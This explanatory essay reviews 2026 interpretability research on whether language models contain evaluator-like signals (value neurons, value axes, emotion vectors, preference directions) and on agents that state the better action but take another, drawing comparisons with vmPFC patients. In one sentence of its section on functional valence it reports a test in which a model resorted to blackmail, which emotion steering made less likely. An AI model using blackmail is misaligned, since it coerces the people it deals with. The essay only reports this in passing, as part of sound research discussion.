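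## Does a language model contain an evaluator that can be removed?

Even a language model that has never received a reward might learn something that works like an evaluator, and several groups looked for one in 2026. They had an advantage over neurologists because they could read every number inside a network, switch off a few, and repeat the test on the same network.

A language model passes each word or part of a word through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, that represents what the network has worked out so far. A *probe* is a small model trained to estimate a quantity from the activations, such as the chance that an answer is right. *Ablation* means switching off part of the network to see what it can no longer do. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations to see how behaviour changes. A probe shows only that the activations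 contain the information, while ablation and steering test whether the network uses it.

"Evaluator" could refer to at least three things here: *expected success*, *preference*, and *felt valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. An accountant filling in a simple tax return may be almost certain of getting it right (expected success), wish to be doing something else (preference), and feel bored (felt valence). A network could have one of these without the others.

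### Switching off 1 per cent of a layer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) came closest to a lesion study. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations, partway through an answer, whether the final answer would be right (1) or wrong (0). They adjusted each estimate towards the next one, as is done with a value function in reinforcement learning. Then they discarded the activations that the probe relied on least.

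The probe predicted about as well from less than 1 per cent of a layer's activations as from all of them. Xu and colleagues call the units in this small subset "value neurons", though each is a position in a list of numbers, not a brain cell. Given one question that a model would answer correctly and one it would get wrong, the probe rated the first higher about 67 per cent of the time, before the model had written anything. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

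The ablation used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning. The researchers set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also zeroed the same share of other neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy, layer 2 | Average accuracy, layers 2 to 5 |
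|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| Neurons from a probe trained to predict the next word | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 74.6% | 71.6% |
| Neurons that Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, rates as important | 74.8% | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 cut accuracy to 1.2 per cent. Four more controls in layer 2 targeted parts of the network already known to be unusually large or influential, and the most damaging of these reduced accuracy only to 65.8 per cent.

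Setting the layer 2 value neurons to zero had little effect on factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on a similar set. It fell more on school mathematics problems, from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, and on multiple-choice science questions, from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent.

This looks like a patient who keeps their knowledge but can no longer use it, but it is a single dissociation, and the difference in answer length might explain it. If the ablation introduced an error into 1 per cent of the steps in any answer, a one-step answer would be free of these errors 99 per cent of the time, but a 70-step answer only 0.99⁷⁰, or 49 per cent, of the time. A small general fault could therefore halve a model's score in mathematics while barely affecting its recall. To show a double dissociation, researchers would have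 to find other neurons whose loss impairs recall but not mathematics.

The recall tests also covered only layer 2, where the ablation harmed the model's mathematical performance the least. The ablation in layer 5 may have damaged much more than the model's ability to reason.

Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary. A probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may matter because their activations are large, not because they represent value. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

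### A forecast rather than a wish

Even if the ablation is as specific as it seems, "value" has a narrow meaning in this study. The value of a half-finished answer is:

value = P(right) × 1 + P(wrong) × 0 = P(right)

The researchers supplied the 1 and the 0. The neurons carry a forecast of how the model's own work will turn out, which corresponds to probability (P) in the formula for expected value, not utility (U). A student who hopes to fail an exam can forecast the mark as accurately as one who hopes to pass.

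Value neurons therefore belong at least as much to the world model as to evaluation, under the definitions used for the patients. Losing them would be more like losing the sense that a calculation has gone wrong than like having EVR's condition.

Expected success can still guide behaviour, because a solver who expects to fail has a reason to try something else. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested this in the language model Qwen3-8B. They started from a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as including a dash, and the only feedback is +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player has worked out the dash rule, each new attempt succeeds at the point where the dash appears.

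Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 300 of these games using 50 rules. Jiang and colleagues ran the text through Qwen and compared its activations on either side of that moment, in the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule:

value axis = average activation after satisfying the rule − average activation before

The axis also separated "before" from "after" for 25 rules not used to build it. On competition mathematics problems, activation along the axis dropped just before the model wrote a word such as "Wait" and changed course. Activation was usually higher for working code than for the same code with bugs or shuffled lines.

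Steering the model's activations towards high value made it backtrack less and made it answer "yes" more often when asked whether its solution would be correct. When the researchers asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, the same steering made "yes" less likely, so it had not just made the model agreeable. In programming tasks, steering towards high value removed comments, while steering towards low value produced long, rambling ones.

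### Confidence without attraction

Jiang and colleagues also found evidence that confidence and preference are partly separate. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick a favourite word, such as "accordion", from a list, which raised the rate at which the copies picked it from 27 per cent to 88 per cent. When the researchers measured the word in the model's own answer, the favourite ranked above the other words on the value axis in 36.2 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent before training. The rise almost disappeared when they measured the same word in the user's list.

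They then steered an option in the user's list, using the original model. Pushing the option along the value axis did not make the model choose it more often. Pushing it along a second axis, which compared paragraphs from before and after the player's first +1, raised the choice rate from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. The rise is small and comes from ten words, but it suggests that the network represents "this is going well" and "this is a good option" in different directions.

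The separation is incomplete, because training a preference also changed the model's confidence. When the retrained copies had to name variables after their favourite word, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they would after a push towards high value. Names based on other words had no such effect.

All of these steering results come from one fairly small model. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the axis may contain quirks of the guessing game they built it from.

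### Does reward create the axis?

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) investigated where a signal like this comes from. They trained several language models to move through a maze of emoji, where stepping on one emoji earned a reward and stepping on another brought a punishment. They chose emoji with no obvious good or bad associations so that the models would have to learn the difference from reward alone.

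After training, the researchers averaged each model's activations on paths that ended at the punished emoji and subtracted the average for other paths. They did the same for the rewarded emoji. The two resulting directions were nearly opposite.

The axis also affected tasks unrelated to mazes. Steering towards the punished end led to gloomy self-reports, refusals, uncertainty and what Han and colleagues call "pathological backtracking", in which the model keeps interrupting sound reasoning to doubt it. Steering towards the rewarded end had the opposite effects.

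Han and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The effects persisted when the researchers changed which emoji earned the reward, and they appeared in models of different sizes and families, with different training algorithms. They also largely persisted when the models learned the maze from examples instead of rewards. Most importantly, a direction taken from a trained model had the same effects on a copy that had not been trained on the maze, and the effects also appeared in models that had only been trained to predict text. The researchers concluded that reward training uses an axis that already exists.

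Xu and colleagues' comparison of a base model with its reward-trained descendants supports the same conclusion. At the strictest cut-off, about 44 per cent of the base model's value neurons were also value neurons in a descendant, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

A model could learn such an axis from text alone. People write differently when their plans are failing, so a network that represents how things are going for the writer can better predict the next sentence. The axis could therefore be knowledge about writers that the network later applies to its own work. If so, finding it in a model trained only to predict text would not show that the model wants anything, though it would mean that reward training can build on an axis that already exists.

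### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

Preferences are harder to study than confidence because there is no correct answer to compare them with. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied them through emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave one "emotion vector" for each word.

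The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the activations changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

To measure preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

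Sofroniew and colleagues then steered half of the activities and left the rest alone. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words that described an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of the choices against a rival would win 77 per cent with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, those that had tracked preferences more closely before steering tended to change them more when added (a correlation of 0.85).

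This is much closer to evaluation than a forecast of success is, because steering changed how likely the model was to choose the same activities. However, the model only chose between descriptions of the activities and never did them. Steering might also have changed what the activities seemed to involve. If the "hostile" vector made "format data into tables" look like part of a hostile plan, the preference would have changed because the world model did.

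### A preference that survived ablation

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of tasks to choose between, estimated each task's utility from the choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities from the models' activations. The direction they found in Gemma-3-27B predicted the model's choices between new tasks, and steering along it changed those choices. The direction's response also reversed when the model took on an evil persona, so it did not depend on the task's content alone.

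*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) also reports that ablating the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, and that steering had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The direction can evidently influence Gemma's choices but is not necessary for them. Perhaps other parts of the network carry the same preferences, or the direction influences choices only when a researcher makes it unnaturally strong. Similarly, activity in the human vmPFC tracks enjoyment, but people with damage there can still enjoy things.

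### Adding a feeling to the facts

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried to model the somatic-marker hypothesis, which holds that feelings help turn knowledge into choice. Glover used a small version of Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, and a tool that splits the model's activations into thousands of simpler features. Of these, 310 responded to emotional text but not to neutral text. Glover recorded which features stood out while the model read about an experience and built a vector from them. When the model later faced a related situation, Glover added the vector to its activations.

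The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured or delayed, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. Glover tested it with these facts in the prompt, with the emotion vector added, with both, and with neither. The table shows how often it chose the red path.

| | No emotion vector | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 20% | 22% |
| Facts | 52% | 80% |

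Glover compares the model with facts alone to a vmPFC patient, and the model with both the facts and the vector to a healthy person. The results fit Damasio's account, because the vector was useful only when the model also had the facts.

But each figure comes from only 40 valid answers, and the model was strongly biased towards blue and towards whichever path came first. When the blue path came first, the model chose well 10 per cent of the time with facts alone and 70 per cent with both facts and the vector. The overall figures imply that when the red path came first, it chose well about 95 per cent of the time with facts alone and 90 per cent with both. So the vector helped only by overcoming the model's bias towards the blue path when it came first.

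The vector also had to be so strong that it disrupted the model's writing. At that strength, about half of the responses turned into unrelated stories, and Glover counted only the valid ones. A meaningless vector of the same strength, which none of the four conditions included, might also have weakened the bias enough for the facts to take effect.

The experiment adds an emotion-like signal to a model that chooses badly, which is the reverse of a lesion. A closer parallel to vmPFC damage would start with a model that uses the facts well and remove its emotion features. If the model could still say which path was dangerous but took it anyway, that would count as a dissociation. The study is a small demonstration that an injected vector can affect what a model does with information in its prompt.

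### Is any of this pleasure or pain?

Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, set out what it would take to show that a model has *functional valence*, meaning states that function as pleasant and unpleasant feelings do, whether or not they are conscious. At minimum, the model must have an internal state that can be positive or negative, varies in strength, comes and goes, and responds systematically to events. Williams accepts that the states Han, Sofroniew and their colleagues found meet these conditions.

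Other states could meet them too. A preference can be strong without its satisfaction feeling good. A person can judge that a disaster is terrible, or that a friend is miserable, without feeling the same. An actor can portray pain for a whole evening without being hurt. Williams therefore proposes four more demanding tests:

- **Motivation:** Does the state make the system seek more of what is happening, or try to stop it?
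- **Common currency:** Does it put different kinds of option on one scale and so guide the choice between them?
- **Ownership:** Does the system treat the state as its own, and not just as a description of somebody?
- **Bias:** Does it colour attention, memory, the reading of ambiguous situations and sensitivity to losses, as moods do in people and animals?

Han and colleagues' axis does poorly on the first test. Steering a model along it makes the model doubt itself or refuse, but an estimate of how well things are going may cause good or bad feelings without being a feeling itself. Williams points out that a calm chess player can track how well a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure, and that people often grow more anxious as they near a goal. The same objection applies even more strongly to Xu and colleagues' value neurons and Jiang and colleagues' value axis, since both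 track expected success.

Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors are least convincing on ownership, because the network uses the same vectors for the assistant's emotions, the user's and those of characters in stories. The vectors may therefore represent beliefs about how somebody feels. In one test, steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made the model less likely to resort to blackmail, which doesn't fit a simple scale from pleasant to unpleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their "functional emotions" don't imply any subjective experience.

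The nearest thing to a test of motivation is an experiment in *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) that let models end a conversation. Models tended to leave the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, which resembles an animal escaping from something unpleasant. But Williams notes that the link was much stronger in some models than in others. A model trained to recognise inappropriate requests might also end such conversations and describe them as unhappy without feeling anything.

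Gilg and colleagues' direction looks most like a common currency, because it puts different tasks on one scale and can change which one the model picks. Williams considers this the strongest evidence so far for such a mechanism. But even a real common currency would be only weak evidence of valence, because brains seem to have several value signals, some of which have little to do with pleasure. The direction also depends on the model's persona, so role-play remains a possible explanation.

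A separate experiment in Glover bears on the fourth test. The model first read about being robbed and injured in a warehouse district, and later continued a story set on a quiet street after dark. When the model had the emotion vector but no stated facts, another model rated its continuations as more threatening, at 4.88 out of 10 compared with 3.45 without the vector. This resembles the way people in a bad mood tend to read ambiguous situations pessimistically. But the vector came from frightening text, so it may just have made the model write more frightening text. If it also led the model to judge an ambiguous loan or medical result more pessimistically, tone would be a less likely explanation.

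### Which evaluator did each study find?

| Study | What the researchers did | What changed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Zeroed 1% of one layer | Reasoning collapsed and recall survived | Expected success, provisionally |
| Jiang and colleagues | Steered along the value axis | Confidence, backtracking and comments | Expected success |
| Han and colleagues | Steered along an axis from maze training | Confidence, backtracking, refusals and tone | Success or failure relative to a goal |
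| Sofroniew and colleagues | Steered with emotion vectors | Stated choices between activities | Influence of emotion concepts on preference |
| Gilg and colleagues | Steered along a preference direction, then ablated it | Steering changed choices, but ablation hardly did | A preference signal that the model can do without |
| Glover | Added an emotion vector to stated facts | Choices between two paths | Influence on choice, very provisionally |

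None of these studies shows that a language model feels anything as good or bad. The evidence is strongest for expected success, because three groups found similar signals using different methods. But a system could predict its own success without preferring one outcome to another.

A model's preferences are removable in the sense that matters for the question about patients only if the model can stop favouring any option while still accurately predicting what each one leads to. Neither ablation showed this. Xu and colleagues' ablation damaged the model's reasoning, so it could hardly have left those predictions intact. After Gilg and colleagues' ablation, the model went on choosing much as before.

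## Why do language-model agents know the better action and take another?

Language models often correctly describe what to do and then do something else, even without any ablation. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. They study it in *agents*, which are models that choose a series of actions. To measure the gap, they compare what an agent states, or what a probe decodes from its activations, with what the agent does in the same situation.

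Such a gap can come from mistakes in execution rather than from evaluation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out a correct algorithm but make mistakes carrying out its steps. Having an ordinary computer program run the algorithm avoids the problem. Similarly, a person who can explain long division may forget to carry a digit despite caring very much about the answer.

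### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a *bandit* task, which resembles the card game. A model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from several coloured buttons. Each button pays random amounts around its own hidden average, so the model has to try unfamiliar buttons before it can know which is best.

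The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, to follow a standard rule that gives every button a score. A simple version is:

score = average payment so far + √(1 ÷ number of presses)

A button that has paid 0.54 on average over four presses scores 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about, and an untried button automatically comes first. The model had to write down the rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. It counted as "knowing" if its calculations put the right button on top, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. "Doing" was the button it then pressed. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) give the full breakdown in the conference version of the paper:

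| | Pressed the top-scoring button | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations right | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Calculations wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The first row adds up to 90 per cent, though the text gives 87. When the model had identified the right button, it pressed that button only about a quarter of the time, and 64 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

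The middle column includes only presses that weren't the top-scoring choice, so in each of those cases an untried button must have scored highest. The model had worked out that it should try a new button, but it pressed one it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it almost matched the standard rule. It could therefore choose well among buttons it had tried, and its main problem was exploring.

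Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of Gemma 2 on the models' own reasoning, and both earned more afterwards. The share of buttons the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and it became less likely to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history. The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they report scores for knowing and doing only for the untrained 27B model.

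*PaperGuide* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with a three-button version of the test. When it had identified the right button, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to read scientific papers pressed it 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size. However, each model identified the right button in fewer than one in five decisions.

### Separating a bad choice from a bad map

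In the button game, the researchers gave the model a rule for valuing its options. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to infer an agent's own values from its choices. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step and made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. They compared the move it made after writing out its reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

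Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its values, the researchers looked for the numbers that best explained its moves, assuming that it tends to move to positions it values more. They then calculated its *regret*, the value it lost compared with the best move for its true position, averaged over the positions it might be in. Regret has two parts:

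belief-action gap = value of the best move given the belief − value of the chosen move

value of missing information = expected value of choosing after learning the true position − value of the best move given the belief

In a hypothetical example from Okcu and colleagues, an agent is unsure which cell it is in. It moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average across the possible cells. Moving up would have been worth 3.95, and learning its position before choosing would have raised the expected value to 5.34. The belief-action gap is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, which the agent lost by not acting on its belief. It lost the other 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39 because it didn't know where it was, so that loss comes from the world model.

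| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by more than 40 per cent, but not by giving the agent a clearer map. On positions absent from its training data, the probe identified the agent's exact location 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. This may be because the activations just before a move mostly represent the move itself, which would make the position harder to read.

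The fall in the gap also depends on the estimated values, which are rough. In new positions, they predicted only 29 per cent of the immediate moves and 45 per cent of the moves after reasoning. Guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. If the estimates are poor, sensible moves can look inconsistent. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the improvement may come from a better fit after reasoning.

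Direct questions provide other evidence that the agent had information it didn't use. In three decisions it tried to walk into a wall, and each time, when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers chose these cases because they were failures, and they asked the questions separately from the decisions. The questions may therefore have drawn out a fact that the model had not used when it moved. The same doubt would apply to the woman who burned on the beach if she had predicted the burn only when someone asked.

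The agent often changed its preferred move while reasoning, but its knowledge of its surroundings rarely changed at the same time. Across 682 changes of move, the accuracy of its answers about nearby walls, the key and the door changed only 14 times.

When the researchers added a sentence to the agent's written reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct, the agent's preferred move changed in 62.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how strongly it had favoured its first choice. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6 per cent of cases.

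Editing the activations gave much weaker control. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations in a short stretch of reasoning with those from a decision that favoured another move produced that other move in 20.8 per cent of cases. The edits covered only certain layers and one stretch of text, so the information could still guide the agent through the layers and text that were not edited.

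### Telling a model what it already knows

Restating the facts might help an agent that has the right facts but doesn't use them. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested this mainly on fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, but also on GPT-6.1, which does reason. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, between 73 and 85 per cent of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The true share may be lower for GPT-6.1, because many of its supposed errors in the simulated games were as good as the official answer.

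The researchers also built problems in which a few facts and an ordered list of rules determined the right action. JEV, one of the fast systems, chose correctly 79 per cent of the time when given a full record of events and every time when given a short list of the facts. Adding JEV's own earlier answers about the facts to the full record raised its score to 97 per cent. JEV could identify each fact but had trouble collecting them from a long record before applying the rules. GPT-6.1 scored 93 per cent and gained almost nothing from its own answers, because most of its errors came from misreading a fact.

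In simulated household tasks, JEV's main trouble was planning. Giving it a list of relevant facts improved its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, improved it by 16.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes to read models' beliefs about hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's strategy. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have earned more than the models' actual choices in about 95 per cent of games, but putting the beliefs in the prompt did not consistently improve the results. One cause was a bias towards certain letters used to label the actions, regardless of the actions' consequences.

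### Noticing a problem and responding badly

An agent may also do badly because it lacks information it needs. To account for this, Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, compared agents with a reference policy that received the same weekly reports. Each agent managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion came and went. Every week it placed an order and explained what it thought was happening.

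The researchers also calculated the cost of a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all warning signs. An agent's score is:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

In one game, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 relative to the simple rule and the reference policy saved $2,169, so the agent's skill was 562 ÷ 2,169 = 0.26. Each agent played 50 games.

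| Agent | Problems it named | Average skill | Games in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 |

All four agents detected most of the problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that detected none. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents failed mainly at acting on their diagnoses.

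The examples suggest that some failures were bad forecasts. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, then ordered nothing because it had 104 units on the way, many of them delayed by the congestion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units, even though customers bought about 20 a week and 117 were already in transit. Either agent could have named the problem correctly and misjudged how long it would last. The reference policy had an advantage because it knew the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the agents had only a general description.

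Even after naming a problem correctly, the agents ran out of stock in 24 to 34 per cent of the affected weeks. They ran out less often in weeks when they missed a problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice, so the stockout rate doesn't measure how much damage came from failing to act.

### How far does the likeness to patients go?

The closest human parallel to Gemma 2 is the few patients with vmPFC damage who could say which card decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Both the patients and the model went back to options that had brought rewards before, despite their own stated conclusions. The parallel is imperfect because the patients had tried every deck, whereas the model avoided buttons it had never pressed.

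Li and colleagues found that language-model agents can behave like the patients who could say that a rule had changed but carried on as before. The researchers changed one detail in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four systems answered every question about the new record correctly, but switched to the required action in only 22 to 57 per cent of cases. Knowing and acting can also be separate in safety training. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some models represent recognising harm separately from declining a request.

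There is little sign that any of these failures lies in valuing, and JEV's results are the clearest evidence against it. A reminder of the facts corrected most of JEV's errors on the constructed problems, but it should do little for someone who can't use values. JEV's trouble on those problems came before valuing, in bringing the relevant facts together.

A failure to compare is more plausible for Gemma 2, which had the scores but didn't press the button with the highest one. But the scores came from a rule the researchers imposed, so the model may instead have preferred buttons that had already given a reward. Okcu and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations either, because they inferred the agent's values from the same moves they were trying to explain.

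A better test would copy the experiment in which people ate their fill of one food. Researchers could tell the grid agent that the goal was now worthless and that another cell earned the reward, then ask it where each move would lead and what each cell was worth. If it answered correctly but still headed for the old goal, it would resemble the vmPFC patients who kept pressing the button for a food they no longer wanted.

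None of these experiments could reveal a failure to start, because the grid agent had to name a direction at every step and the stock manager had to submit a decision before the next week could begin. When Claude Sonnet 5 ordered nothing, it gave a reason for waiting, unlike the man who stood with his hands on the lawn mower. Like any program, a language model produces nothing until someone runs it, and this is not a loss of drive.

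"Prompting" means different things in the two cases. An instruction to move seemed to get the man with the lawn mower to do what he already intended. The prompts that helped JEV gave it a summary or a sub-goal. The sentence that redirected the grid agent recommended a move the agent had ranked second, so it changed the agent's preference rather than helping the agent act on one it already had.

The patients had also lost an ability. EVR was prudent before his tumour, so his later decisions are evidence about what the injury took away. Nobody has shown that language-model agents ever reliably acted on what they could state, so they may fail to do so only because training never connected stating the better action with taking it.
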